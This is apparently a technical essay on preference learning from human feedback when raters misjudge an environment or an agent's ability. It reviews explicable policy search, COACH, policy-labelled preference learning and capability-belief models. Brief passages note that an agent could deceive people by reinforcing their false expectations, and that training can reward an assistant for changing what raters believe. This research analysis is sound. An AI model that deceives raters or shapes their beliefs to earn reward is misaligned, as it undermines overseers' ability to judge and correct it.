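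Gong and Zhang acknowledge that finding the unique score could require optimising over all pairs of runs, which isn't feasible, so they normalise the learned scores instead. This fixes the constant and the scale by convention, but the scores no longer have the same units as the entropies. Suppose normalising halves $u_H$ at the pond. For the rater who knows that the ice fails half the time, the step out of M now averages −0.35 from $u_H$ and +0.69 from $\mathcal{H}_P$, so the robot earns a bonus for walking on thin ice.

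Another problem is that Gong and Zhang write the score as $u_H(s,a)$ and give their network only the state and action, but the formula also depends on the next state. This makes no difference if each action has only one possible result. If chance is involved, training in an unchanged environment needs only the average score over an action's real outcomes, so a function of state and action could be enough. However, fitting individual clips with a logistic curve does not generally produce that average. A rater who thinks the ice fails 1% of the time would, in 99% of comparisons, judge a successful step out of M more expected than a fall. The network gives both the same score because they have the same state and action, so it always predicts an even split.

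### What the question separates at the pond

In case 1, the rater thinks the safe ice fails half the time, so they estimate that crossing is worth 9 points less than going round. Suppose the rater also expects the robot to choose well, with occasional mistakes that follow the logistic curve. The rater then expects the robot to step onto the ice with probability $\Lambda(-9) \approx 0.0001$. The table compares the rater's expectedness scores with the true reward.

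| Step | Expectedness score | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| S to M | −9.00 | −1 |
| S to L1 | −0.0001 | −1 |
| L1 to L2 | 0 | −1 |
| L2 to goal | 0 | 9 |
| M to goal | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | 9 |
| M to a fall | ln 0.5 ≈ −0.69 | −11 |

The scores of the two opening steps differ by 9, and so do their regrets as this rater sees them. The rater would therefore give the same answers to "which is better?" and "which is more expected?". This holds whenever raters judge by regret and expect near-optimal choices with logistic mistakes, because

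$$\ln \tilde\pi(a \mid s) = A^*(s,a) - \ln \sum_{a'} e^{A^*(s,a')},$$

with the advantages calculated from the rater's belief. The last term depends only on the state, so it cancels when both clips start in the same place. Someone who received only these labels could not tell which question the rater had answered.

At the next step, the rater finds a safe crossing and a fall equally expected, at $\ln 0.5$ each, although their rewards differ by 20. Asked which is better, a rater who judges by partial return would almost always choose the safe crossing, while one who judges by regret would again choose each half the time. Asking someone who thinks the ice fails nine times in ten could also distinguish expectedness from regret. This person would call the fall more expected in 90% of comparisons, even though the two still have equal regret.

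The table also shows why the score cannot replace the task reward. An ordinary step on land and the step that reaches the goal both score 0, because the rater is equally sure of each. Even with the task reward added, expectations can determine the route. Crossing earns 1 point more than going round but adds about 9.7 to the divergence, so the robot crosses in most runs only if $\lambda$ is below about 0.10.

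When people say which behaviour is better, their answers may already partly reflect which one they expect. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites evidence that people comparing written answers tend to favour those to which a base model (a language model before any training on feedback) assigns higher probability, even when the answers are equally correct. A reward model that fitted these comparisons perfectly would keep this bias, and more data would not remove it. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that language models used as judges also favour text that they can easily predict, whoever wrote it.

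A preference for likely text isn't always a mistake, since very unlikely text is often incoherent. The likelihood a base model assigns to an answer is also only a rough proxy for what a particular rater expected to read. Still, the evidence suggests that asking people which option is more expected, instead of which is better, may change how much their answers reflect expectations and how much they reflect values, without making them reflect only one.

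### Four navigation tasks

Gong and Zhang first tested their method with simulated raters. A robot started in the upper left corner of a seven-by-seven area and moved continuously, with some random error. Reaching the goal earned 100 points, falling into a pit cost 100 and each step cost 1, with a further reward for progress towards the goal. The raters shared this reward but had false dynamics beliefs:

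- In tasks 1 and 2, the rater thought the robot moved less reliably near the pit. In reality, its movements were equally reliable everywhere. The pit was in a different place in each task.
- In task 3, one road to the goal was icy and the other sandy. The rater thought the robot would slip on ice and cope well with sand. In reality, it handled ice well and easily got stuck in sand.
- Task 4 was the same except that the robot could get through the sand, only more slowly.

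They compared their method with three others. Soft actor-critic, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, used only the task reward. Christiano and colleagues' method used only the raters' answers. Policy shaping trained one policy on each source and multiplied the two policies' action probabilities. The table gives the average return over 100 runs, followed by the reported explicability score.

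| Task | Explicable policy search | Task reward only | Answers only | Policy shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95.5 / 94.9 | 97.5 / 92.6 | 74.5 / 73.0 | 93.9 / 89.2 |
| 2 | 94.1 / 92.1 | 95.7 / 91.0 | 23.3 / 20.9 | 95.6 / 90.7 |
| 3 | 96.8 / 94.7 | 94.5 / 91.9 | −50.8 / −50.8 | −178.8 / −181.5 |
| 4 | 92.4 / 92.2 | 93.3 / 90.8 | 26.5 / 26.5 | 90.1 / 90.1 |

Explicable policy search has the highest explicability score in every task, but the scores are hard to interpret. They are supposed to be negated KL divergences, which cannot be above zero, yet most are close to 90 and nearly equal to the returns. They may include the return by mistake. Subtracting it would leave a divergence of 2.1 for explicable policy search in task 3 and 0.03 for the method that used answers alone, so explicable policy search would no longer rank first in that task.

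The robot's routes are better evidence. In tasks 1 and 2, the robot trained on the task reward alone took the shortest path, while the robot using explicable policy search detoured around the pit. In task 3, the robot using explicable policy search took the icy road, against the rater's expectation, because crossing the sand would have lost too many points. In task 4, it took the sandy road, as the rater expected, and scored about one point less than the robot trained on the task reward alone. Policy shaping failed in task 3 because two opposed policies can cancel each other out when multiplied. If one policy gives two actions probabilities of 0.1 and 0.9 and the other gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the product favours neither action.

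Nobody asked the simulated raters "which is better?", so the poor results for answers alone do not show that this question works badly. The method that used answers alone received the same expectation labels as explicable policy search and treated them as its only reward. Gong and Zhang blame its failure on the difficulty of learning from sparse or delayed rewards. Another likely reason, at least in task 3, is that the labels favoured a road where the robot got stuck.

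When Gong and Zhang gave the simulated rater correct beliefs, the robot behaved like the one trained on the task reward alone, and perhaps learned slightly faster. In the main comparison, they set $\lambda$ by hand for each task, between 2.0 and 2.8. When they varied it from 0 to 3, the robot's behaviour was close to the optimal route at low settings and close to the expected one at high settings. A designer who cannot inspect the rater's expectations would find it harder to choose a good setting.

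### Braking on sleet

For the study with people, Gong and Zhang used a simulated car on a motorway. The car ahead suddenly slows down, and the agent can brake, accelerate, change lanes in either direction or do nothing. Braking works well on a normal road but badly on sleet, where changing lanes is safer.

The researchers recruited 15 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and excluded one who failed a check involving a collision. The remaining 14 rated the importance of speed, distance to the car ahead, relative speed and staying in lane. Their average ratings became the weights of the task reward, and distance had the largest weight. The participants then saw the car brake on a normal road and chose the braking behaviour they would expect on a sleety day. Twelve of the 14 chose effective braking.

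Gong and Zhang attribute this to availability bias, people's tendency to overestimate the likelihood of events that come to mind easily. That may be right, since most driving is on dry roads. But the participants had just watched the car brake effectively, so the demonstration may have influenced them more than any lasting belief about sleet.

The 14 participants also compared pairs of clips to train the agents. New participants, who knew that the road was sleety, then rated the behaviour of all three agents from 1 to 10. The paper reports 11 valid responses, while Gong's dissertation gives the same averages for 15.

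| Training method | What the car did | Average rating (standard deviation) | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicable policy search | Braked, then changed lanes | 7.6 (2.4) | 11.0 |
| Task reward only | Changed lanes at once | 5.0 (2.3) | 11.9 |
| Answers only | Braked and stayed in lane | 5.9 (2.2) | 9.6 |

The car trained on answers alone came dangerously close to the car ahead. The car trained with explicable policy search braked as people expected and then moved out of danger. Its return was slightly lower than that of the car that changed lanes at once.

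Gong and Zhang report a significant difference between the ratings (p = 0.037), but their test treats the 33 ratings as independent. Each of the 11 participants rated all three agents, and a generous person may rate everything highly, so the p-value isn't reliable. The test also only checks whether any of the three averages differ. Even if the ratings were independent, the 1.7-point gap between explicable policy search and answers alone would have a standard error of about 1. The 2.6-point gap between explicable policy search and the car trained on the task reward is clearer.

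Gong and Zhang describe the highest-rated car as the "most preferable", so the ratings measure how much participants liked the behaviour rather than how much they expected it. A person could expect the car to brake and still dislike watching it get too close to another car.

The first group may not have compared clips by how expected they were. The main paper describes the question as which segment is more expected, but the supplement by Gong and Zhang says participants selected their "preferred behavior" from pairs the researchers had chosen by hand. An earlier abstract, *Explicable Policy Search via Preference-Based Learning under Human Biases*, also describes the feedback in terms of people's preferences. If participants chose what they preferred, the "expectedness score" fitted to their choices is an ordinary learned reward. The study still shows that combining such a function with a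 task reward can produce behaviour that people like.

### When answers reflect expectation

Calling the fitted function an expectedness score depends on several assumptions about the rater, and each can fail in a different way.

Gong and Zhang assume noisy rationality, which means that raters work out what the agent should do given their own reward and dynamics belief, and expect better actions more often. The formula for $u_H$ doesn't depend on this assumption, and would also describe a rater who expects the robot to repeat whatever it did yesterday. The assumption matters when someone wants to infer the rater's values from $u_H$, because if it fails, a high score may only reflect what the rater is used to seeing. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest a noisily rational model as one way to estimate a person's expectations from a reward the person has written, and that estimate would have the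 same weakness.

The raters' answers must also depend on probabilities in the way the logistic formula describes, and Gong and Zhang's example shows why they might not. An observer who doesn't know about a strong wind expects a drone to fly almost straight to its destination. The drone can fly a smooth curve or a less efficient zigzag that stays closer to the straight line. Gong and Zhang think the observer would find the zigzag more expected because it looks more like the straight path. But the observer may have given both paths a probability of practically zero, and probability does not measure resemblance. If raters compare resemblance, $u_H$ will measure that instead and lose its link to the KL divergence. The plan distances in *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* were designed to capture resemblance, and Gong and Zhang mention combining the two approaches as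 future work.

People's beliefs must stay fairly stable while they answer. Gong and Zhang consider this a reasonable assumption for cognitive biases that are hard to change, but not when people lack information. If a rater comes to trust the ice partway through, the early answers describe expectations the rater no longer has, and fitting all the answers together mixes old and new beliefs.

A robot that follows expectations can also preserve a false belief. If it always goes round the pond, the rater never sees that the ice is safe. The stability assumption then holds because the robot avoids the evidence that would change the rater's mind. *Explicablility as Minimizing Distance from Expected Behavior* describes an extreme case in which an agent deceives people by conforming to or reinforcing their wrong expectations. Gong suggests that an agent should instead detect the difference and use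 its behaviour to teach people how the environment works.

The derivation also assumes that raters can see both states and actions. If they see only where the robot goes, their expectation covers every action that could have taken it there:

$$\tilde p(s' \mid s) = \sum_a \tilde\pi(a \mid s)\,\tilde P(s' \mid s, a).$$

A rater who sees a car slide on sleet towards the one ahead may not know whether it is braking. The slide may surprise them because they think the car should have braked, or because they think it did brake and should have stopped. An algorithm that assumes the rater saw that the car was braking could attribute the surprise to the wrong cause.

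Finally, the rater and agent must have the same goal in mind. The method is still valid if their rewards differ in other ways, such as how much they care about comfort. But if the rater at the pond thinks the robot is delivering something to L2, they would expect it to stop there, and $u_H$ would penalise the last step to the real goal. Research on legible motion deals with this problem by choosing movements that reveal which of several goals a robot has.

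Gong and Zhang also assume that the person only watches. If the person works in the same space, their actions affect what the robot can do, and they may change those actions depending on what they expect the robot to do. The calculation would then have to include the person's behaviour.

### Adding limits for safety and performance

Explicable policy search adds expectations to the task reward, so a high expectedness score can compensate for poor performance. Hanni, Montaño and Zhang (2025), in *Safe Explicable Policy Search*, replace the weighted sum with limits:

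$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t u_H\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r\Big] \ge d_0 \quad \text{and} \quad \mathbb{E}_{p}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t C_i\Big] \le d_i.$$

The first limit sets a minimum return, and the others cap costs $C_i$ for dangerous events such as collisions. A designer can interpret $d_0$ more easily than $\lambda$. In case 1 at the pond, a minimum return of 6.5 would let the robot give up 1 point to take the expected road. A minimum of 7.5 would make it cross in at least half of its runs.

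They also remove the two entropy terms, which had needed a scale of their own. The agent then aims for the most expected behaviour it can produce within the limits, instead of trying to match the whole distribution of expected runs. If a rater expects the robot to take the first of two equally good routes 73% of the time, the original objective makes the robot take it 73% of the time, while the new one makes the robot take it every time.

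Hanni and colleagues trained the agent with an adapted version of constrained policy optimisation, an algorithm that keeps each policy update small and is designed to stay within the limits throughout training. They derived a direct solution for updates with one performance limit and one safety limit.

They tested it in two simulated tasks and with a physical robot arm:

- In the first simulation, an agent had to reach a goal without entering hazardous areas. The simulated user did not know about the hazards but expected the agent to avoid some boxes that looked fragile. The agent trained on the task reward pushed a box, and the ones trained on expectations or on a weighted sum entered the hazards. The new method avoided both.
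- In the second, the user expected the agent to press two buttons before going to the goal, although moving away from the goal cost reward. Without a minimum return, the agent pressed both. With one, it pressed only the nearer button. A version with a weighted sum also pressed the nearer button but wandered off course.
- The robot arm had to pass a cup, which the user expected it to place nearby, but a glass was in the way. Following expectations alone, the arm tipped over a plastic bottle that stood in for the glass. With the limits, it gently pushed the obstacle aside first and then placed the cup near the user.

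The first comparison favours the new method because the other agents received no information about the safety costs during training. It shows that expectations do not protect an agent from dangers the user doesn't know about, but the second simulation compares limits with weighted sums better. The results of both simulations are averages over only three training runs.

A larger gap is that Hanni and colleagues assume the expectedness score is already available. They wrote down their users' expectations themselves instead of collecting answers from people, so the experiments cannot show whether the method works with a score that has a free constant, an arbitrary scale or the wrong inputs. An error in the score would not change the limits, but it would change which behaviour the agent chooses within them.

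The limits also apply to averages, so single runs can still be dangerous. Suppose the ice breaks half the time and the learned score is higher for stepping onto it, as a score fitted only to the opening steps in case 2 would be. If the designer allows falls in at most 5% of runs, the robot can satisfy the limit by crossing in one run out of ten and falling in half of those. Hanni and colleagues acknowledge this problem and suggest adding a shield, a separate mechanism that blocks unsafe actions. They also warn that sometimes no policy can satisfy both a performance limit and a safety limit. The designer can then accept a lower return, but Hanni and colleagues don't yet have a method for deciding how much lower.

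## When the person is wrong about what the agent can do

A person can understand an environment perfectly and still be wrong about the agent in it. Suppose a self-driving car can reach its goal by a short road along a cliff or a longer one inland, with the same rewards as at the pond. The only danger is that the car steers badly at the cliff road's single bend and goes over the edge. If this happens with probability $p$, the cliff road returns $8 - 20p$ on average and the inland road returns 7, so the car should take the cliff road only if it misses the bend less than one time in twenty.

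The arithmetic is the same as for thin ice. But ice can break under any robot, while the best possible policy would never miss a bend. Regret compares each step with that policy, so turning onto the cliff road has zero regret even if the car drives badly. A rater who knows how badly it drives will still prefer the inland road, and an algorithm that assumes preferences are based on regret will mistake this for a dislike of cliff roads. The car is also still learning, so $p$ changes while the rater is answering questions.

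### The same step from three different dogs

MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues found in *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2017) that people's feedback on an action depends on how the agent usually behaves. They asked people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing any green ones. They told each participant that their dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them examples. Bad dogs walked straight through the green squares, alright dogs avoided them by a needlessly long route, and good dogs took the shortest permitted route.

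After every step, participants moved a slider that ran from punishments such as a mild electric shock to praise and treats. The researchers recorded its position as a number from −50 to 50. Each dog made three scripted trips. On the first two it behaved as described, and on the third every dog took the alright route. The table shows the feedback for the first step of the third trip.

| Behaviour on the first two trips | Mean | Median | Standard deviation |
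|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 9.8 | 24 | 22.2 |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 |

People tended to reward the step when a bad dog took it and punish it otherwise. Feedback for bad dogs differed from feedback for each of the other two groups (p < 0.01), but feedback did not differ detectably between those two groups.

MacGlashan and colleagues argue that such feedback resembles an advantage, calculated for the agent's current policy $\pi$ rather than the best one. Suppose the bad, alright and good routes are worth 2, 6 and 8. The alright route then has an advantage of 4 for a dog that usually takes the bad route, 0 for a dog that already takes the alright one, and −2 for a dog that usually takes the good one. This also explains why trainers praise a good action less once the agent performs it regularly. By then $V^\pi(s)$ is close to $Q^\pi(s,a)$, so the advantage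 is close to zero.

The alright dogs don't quite fit. Their third trip was no worse than usual, so the feedback they received should have been close to zero, but it was the most negative of all. If people had judged the step against the best route, that would explain the negative feedback, but they would have punished the bad dogs just as much. Perhaps people responded to both the improvement and the remaining shortfall. They may also have lost patience after two trips, because the dogs were scripted and couldn't respond to their feedback.

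A person who gives feedback may also be trying to teach. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite evidence that annotators often adjust their answers when they think a system will learn from them, and sometimes override their own judgement to instil a norm. A teacher can sensibly praise a mediocre step even when they know a better one exists.

### Feedback that goes out of date

If feedback measures an action's advantage, it is correct only for the policy the agent had at the time. Praise for a bad dog's first detour becomes misleading once the dog knows the shortest route. A reward function fitted to all the feedback would keep rewarding the detour.

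MacGlashan and colleagues demonstrated a related failure on a small wheeled robot. They used TAMER, an earlier method that treats feedback as examples of a fixed reward function and picks the action with the highest predicted reward. The trainer first used many rapid rewards to teach the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, then taught it to move forward when it saw only a cylinder. When both objects were present, the robot correctly stayed still. The trainer rewarded it once for this, and it drove forward. The single reward was much smaller than the earlier burst, so it lowered the predicted reward for staying still below that for moving forward.

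Their own algorithm, COACH, changes the policy directly. If the trainer gives feedback $f$ on action $a$ in state $s$, the policy's parameters $\theta$ change by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\, f\, \nabla_\theta \ln \pi_\theta(a \mid s),$$

where $\alpha$ here is the step size. Positive feedback always makes the action more likely, however small it is compared with earlier feedback. COACH learned five behaviours on the robot in less than two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three that did not require combining simpler skills. One of the researchers did all the training and knew how each algorithm worked, so this demonstrates that COACH can work but says little about how ordinary users would fare.

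In its basic form, COACH uses feedback straight away, so it has little time to go out of date. That is wasteful when people can give only a small amount of it. Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, therefore stored short stretches of experience that ended in feedback and trained on them repeatedly. Their version taught agents in the game Minecraft to complete tasks from images with 10 to 15 minutes of interaction. To allow for changes in the policy, it multiplies each stored step's contribution by

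$$\frac{\pi_{\text{now}}(a \mid s)}{\pi_{\text{then}}(a \mid s)}.$$

Weighting old feedback by the ratio of the agent's new to old action probabilities corrects for how often the agent now chooses the action, but not for how a trainer would now judge it. Suppose an agent took a detour with probability 0.2 when the trainer praised it, and now takes it with probability 0.9. The old praise now counts 4.5 times as much, although the detour's advantage over the agent's usual behaviour has shrunk.

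Comparisons avoid part of the problem. When both actions start in the same state, $V^\pi(s)$ is the same for both and cancels, so a rater who compares the alright route with the good one should prefer the good one whatever the dog usually does. The remaining difference, $Q^\pi(s,a^1) - Q^\pi(s,a^2)$, still depends on what the agent will do next.

On the way to the cliff, this difference is $1 - 20p$. Suppose 500 raters compare the two roads early in training, when the car misses the bend 10% of the time, and another 500 compare them once it no longer misses. If they all know how well the car drives at the time, 27% of the first group and 73% of the second prefer the cliff road. The combined answers split evenly, so the algorithm learns that the roads are equally good, even though the cliff road was one point worse for the early car and is one point better for the later one. More answers in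 the same proportions would reduce the uncertainty in this estimate without correcting it.

In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues trained the reward model on only the latest 3,000 answers, so that new answers would have enough weight as the agent reached new situations. By the end of a run with 5,500 answers, the first 2,500 were no longer used. This rule also removes judgements about earlier versions of the agent, but it discards answers that didn't depend on the agent's ability too, such as a preference for the agent not being shot.

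### Recording which policy made each clip

A less wasteful solution is to keep every answer and record which version of the agent produced each clip. Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) argue in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that, without such labels, regret-based methods treat all clips as if the best possible policy had produced them. In their example, an agent can move to one of two states. The best policy earns 20 points from the first state, while a weaker policy earns 10 from the second. If the clips are pooled without labels, an algorithm can mistake the difference between the two policies for randomness in the environment and conclude that the second state is better.

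Their method scores each step by $Q^{\pi}(s,a) - V^*(s)$, where $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip. Kim and colleagues later applied the same kind of regret to language models. Cho and colleagues prove that, when agents also receive a bonus for varied behaviour, the difference between $Q^*$ and $Q^\pi$ is proportional to the discounted sum of the differences between the optimal policy and $\pi$ in the states that follow. An algorithm can therefore correct for this difference using the policies alone, without knowing the reward. In practice, they approximate the sum over a short stretch of the recorded clip, because simulating the future from every step would take a lot of computation.

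They tested it on six simulated robot-arm tasks, using two collections of clips. The clips in one were of fairly uniform quality, and the other combined clips from policies that succeeded 20% and 50% of the time. The table shows the average success rate over the six tasks when each clip appeared in only one comparison.

| Method | Uniform clips | Mixed clips |
|---|---|---|
| Policy-labelled preference learning | 72% | 66% |
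| Contrastive preference learning (no policy labels) | 51% | 40% |
| Fit a reward first, then train on it | 69% | 58% |

Mixing the policies hurt the method with labels least. That method led contrastive preference learning by 26 points on the mixed clips, but it already led by 21 on the uniform clips, so most of its lead must come from something other than the mixing. On one of the six tasks, sliding a plate, it did worse than both alternatives with uniform clips, though it beat contrastive preference learning with mixed clips. When the policies were unknown, the researchers could treat each clip as if it came from a policy certain to take exactly those actions. This lowered performance slightly with uniform clips and much more with mixed ones.

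A program answered all the comparisons, using regret estimated by a fully trained agent. The experiment therefore shows that labeling each clip with the policy that made it helps an algorithm, but not that people judge clips by that policy. A rater doesn't normally know which policy made the clip, and their answer depends on which policy they imagine will continue from there.

Kim and colleagues illustrate how much this matters with two unfinished stretches of behaviour. One lies on the best path but has earned nothing yet, and the other leads to a mediocre result. A rater who imagines a good continuation prefers the first, while one who imagines a poor continuation may prefer the second. The same could happen with two half-finished proofs. An elegant opening is better if the writer can finish it, but a rater who expects the writer to get lost might prefer a plodding calculation. Raters could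 disagree in this way even if they all want a correct proof and have read every line correctly. These are illustrations rather than experiments, so they don't show how often the problem occurs.

### A preference model with a belief about the agent

Dandekar and colleagues put the rater's view of the agent into the preference model itself in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, whose journal version appeared in 2026. Besides the rater's reward function, preferences then depend on a capability belief, which is what the rater thinks the agent can do. For two actions from the same state, the idea amounts to

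$$P(a^1 \succ a^2) = \Lambda\big(\tilde Q(s,a^1) - \tilde Q(s,a^2)\big),$$

where $\tilde Q(s,a)$ is the return that the rater expects if the agent takes action $a$ and then continues as well as the rater thinks it can.

A rater who thinks the car never misses the bend expects 8 from the cliff road and 7 from the inland road, and picks the cliff road 73% of the time. A rater who thinks the car misses the bend 10% of the time expects only 6 from the cliff road, and picks it 27% of the time. If the rater believes the agent will act perfectly, the model makes the same prediction as regret. Regret can therefore predict people's choices well in a task like the delivery game, where they have just practised driving the van themselves, but badly when they are watching an agent they have reason to doubt.

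Bootstrapped return can also account for a rater's belief about what the agent can do, since the rater may imagine the agent following a bad policy. But its guarantee holds only if that belief stays fixed, which is unlikely when the rater watches the agent improve.

Whether people answer in this way is a separate question from what they ought to believe about the agent, given that an algorithm will train it on their answers. Assuming a perfect agent can backfire, even though training aims for one. Dandekar and colleagues explain why with a choice between a safe option and a risky one that is better only if the agent can carry it out. A rater who assumes perfection recommends the risky option, and the agent learns to attempt something it will get wrong.

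The ideal belief therefore has to match what the agent can really do. Suppose there is a third road, along a hillside, that returns $7.6 - 8p$. The rater picks the best road for the driver they imagine, and the agent learns to take that road. The table shows the true average return.

| The rater thinks the car misses the bend | It never misses | It misses 5% of the time | It misses 20% of the time |
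|---|---|---|---|
| Never (cliff road) | **8** | 7 | 4 |
| 5% of the time (hillside) | 7.6 | **7.2** | 6 |
| 20% of the time (inland) | 7 | 7 | **7** |

The correct belief gives the best result in every column. Neither blanket optimism nor blanket caution does as well, though in this example caution loses at most 1 point and optimism can lose 3.

It is hard to decide which ability the rater should have in mind. Raters can observe the agent's present ability, but the learned reward will guide an agent that has had more training. The agent's final ability would be a better basis for the answers, but nobody knows it yet, and it depends partly on the answers. If raters send a clumsy car inland because it can't handle the bend, the car never practises the bend and still can't handle it at the end of training. The raters' belief then looks correct only because their answers made it true.

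### How much a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues also prove a bound on the damage, which is the size of the disagreement between the rater's belief and the ideal one, divided by $1 - \gamma$, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. To see where such a bound comes from, let $Q^\circ$ be the action values under the ideal belief, and suppose the agent always learns to take the action that the rater values most. Suppose also that the rater misjudges one action in each state, by at most $\delta$. An error of that size can reverse the order of two actions only if their ideal values differ by no more than $\delta$, so each choice costs at most $\delta$. The total loss is the discounted sum of these costs along the agent's path:

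$$\delta + \gamma\delta + \gamma^2\delta + \cdots = \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

At $\gamma = 0.9$ the bound is ten times $\delta$, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ it is a hundred times $\delta$. Small errors can therefore add up over a long task. In most tasks the loss will be far below the bound, because to reach it the rater would have to be wrong about a close decision in every state the agent visits.

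The argument extends to several disagreements if each state has only one misjudged action. But a rater can be too pessimistic about the better of two actions in the same state and too optimistic about the worse one, and together these errors can reverse a difference in value of almost $2\delta$.

Suppose another car makes the same trip every day, with a discount factor of $\gamma = 0.9$ from one trip to the next. The rater slightly underestimates how well it handles bends and greatly overestimates how well it overtakes tractors on the inland road. An action's value is the average reward for today's trip plus 0.9 times the value of all later trips, assuming the car always takes the better road on those trips.

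| | Cliff road | Inland road |
|---|---|---|
| True average reward per trip | 9 | 7.2 |
| Average reward the rater expects | 8.72 | 8.92 |
| Ideal action value | 9 + 0.9 × 90 = 90 | 7.2 + 0.9 × 90 = 88.2 |
| Action value as the rater sees it | 8.72 + 0.9 × 89.2 = 89 | 8.92 + 0.9 × 89.2 = 89.2 |

The rater's value is 1 too low for the cliff road and 1 too high for the inland road, so $\delta = 1$ and the bound allows a loss of at most 10. But the rater prefers the inland road, and a car that takes it every day earns $7.2 / (1 - 0.9) = 72$ instead of 90, a loss of 18. A bound that covers opposite errors in the same state has to be $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$, which is 20 here.

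The doubled bound still shows that answers based on nearly correct beliefs can't do unlimited harm. But the doubling matters to anyone using the bound as a guarantee, because it is natural to make errors in opposite directions. People who think of a robot as a clumsy person, for instance, may underestimate its precision and overestimate its common sense.

### Testing the beliefs in a grid world

Dandekar and colleagues then ran grid-world simulations in which they varied how noisy the agent's actions were and how noisy the simulated rater believed them to be. Raters who assumed a perfect agent often produced worse policies than raters who expected some mistakes. However, when the real noise level was 0.1, a mismatched belief led to a better result than an accurate one.

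With unlimited answers and perfect training, no other belief should beat a correct one, so the exception must come from something the theory leaves out, possibly ordinary variation between runs. A slightly wrong belief can also help when answers are limited, for instance by making the rater's preferences stronger and easier to learn. And in a grid with few routes, many beliefs lead raters to prefer the same one. On the two original roads, every rater who thinks the car misses the bend less than 5% of the time prefers the cliff road, so the exact figure makes no difference within that range. The simulation is better evidence that raters should expect roughly the right amount of error than that they need to be precisely calibrated.

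### Changing people's minds about a driver

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend on their beliefs about what an agent can do. They recruited 259 people for a driving study and showed participants videos that influenced how capable they thought the agent was before asking for their preferences. After excluding some participants, they found that these beliefs had a statistically significant effect on the preferences. This is the most direct evidence so far that a belief about an agent's ability can change which behaviour a person prefers. In the dog experiment, people rated one step at a time, so their feedback could reflect a changing standard for praise even if they still thought the same route was better.

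The result is based only on answers that people gave with high confidence. This filter may remove guesses, which hide a real effect. But the videos may also change how confident people are. Suppose 100 people watch a video of skilled driving and 100 watch a video of clumsy driving, and both groups split evenly between the two roads. After the skilled video, 40 of the 50 who chose the cliff road feel highly confident, but only 20 of the 50 who chose the inland road do. After the clumsy video, the figures are reversed. Among the confident answers, 67% favor the cliff road after the skilled video and 33% after the clumsy one, although the videos did not change anyone's choice.

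An effect on confidence would matter less for training, because most systems record only which clip the rater chose. The effect would probably also be smaller in systems that accept every answer than in the filtered data.

The lack of a difference from the control group is another reason for caution. Comparing two sets of videos can show that impressions of the agent influence answers, but without a clear difference from the control group, it is harder to tell which impression affected the answers, or what people assume about an agent by default. That default matters most in practice, since raters seldom receive a description of the agent's abilities. Warnings about the agent's limits would help if raters tend to assume a capable driver, but might make them too cautious if they already expect mistakes.

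### What to tell the people who compare

Dandekar and colleagues therefore aim to bring raters' beliefs closer to the agent's real abilities. The most direct way is to tell raters what the agent can't do. For the car, raters would need to know how often it misses such a bend, because they can't tell from "it sometimes makes mistakes" whether it misses more or less often than one time in twenty. Even an exact figure helps only if raters can weigh it properly, and few people have a reliable feeling for the difference between a 2% and an 8% risk.

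Dandekar and colleagues distinguish truthful calibration from manipulation, but one can easily become the other. A developer who wants a cautious car could get the desired answers by exaggerating its clumsiness to raters. The learned reward would then reflect the developer's preference while appearing to reflect the raters'. Developers can avoid this by telling raters the car's measured failure rate, even when it makes the car look good.

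Showing people the agent's current behaviour requires no forecast or statistics. It suits methods like COACH, in which people respond to the agent as it is and the algorithm uses their feedback immediately. The behaviour also has to be easy to interpret. Arumugam and colleagues had their agent always take its most probable action, although the method's mathematics assumes random choices, because trainers struggled to judge an agent that kept varying its actions. Trainers may then not notice an action that the agent would otherwise take one time in ten. If an error is rare but fatal, such as missing a bend, a few demonstrations can easily make people think the car is safe.

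When raters base their answers on the agent's current behaviour, developers also need to record which version of the agent the raters saw. They can then give old answers less weight, or ask some of the questions again after the agent improves. The same applies when developers reuse comparisons to train a newer, more capable model. Raters may have preferred a simple plan to an ambitious one only because the older model would have failed at the ambitious one.

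The alternative is to ask raters to ignore what the agent might do after the clip. Christiano and colleagues told raters to judge only the events they saw in the clip. If raters can do this, wrong beliefs about the agent don't affect their answers, and the answers remain valid when the agent improves. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues had mixed success in training people to judge in a chosen way, so the instruction alone doesn't guarantee that raters will judge this way.

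It also discards what raters know about what is likely to happen after a clip ends. A clip that ends as the car turns onto the cliff road contains nothing to judge, so a rater who follows the instruction should call it a tie with the turn inland. The clips have to include the bend, and enough attempts at it for the algorithm to learn how bad a fall is. The agent can then learn from experience how often it falls, and choose its road accordingly. Having raters judge the outcomes while the agent learns the odds makes sense wherever the consequences fit into a clip, because raters know more about how bad a crash is than about how often this particular car will crash. Where the consequences come much later, raters have to imagine them, and they should then know which agent's behaviour to imagine.

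## When the person cannot see the outcome or must predict it

Suppose a clip ends as the robot at the pond steps onto the ice, so the rater has to guess what happens next. If the robot made the trip an hour ago and the camera then failed, developers can go and look, then show the rater more of what happened. If the robot is still on the ice, there is no outcome yet, and developers can only wait for one or simulate it.

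People who rate language-model assistants face both problems. They seldom see the web pages an assistant read or the commands it ran, and they usually rate its advice before acting on it. Much of their evidence comes from the assistant, so training can reward the assistant for changing what they believe.

### Judging a run from its log

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, consider a rater who sees only observations, such as a log file. From the observations $o(\tau)$ of a run $\tau$, the rater forms a belief $B$ about which run took place. They then judge the run by the return they think it had:

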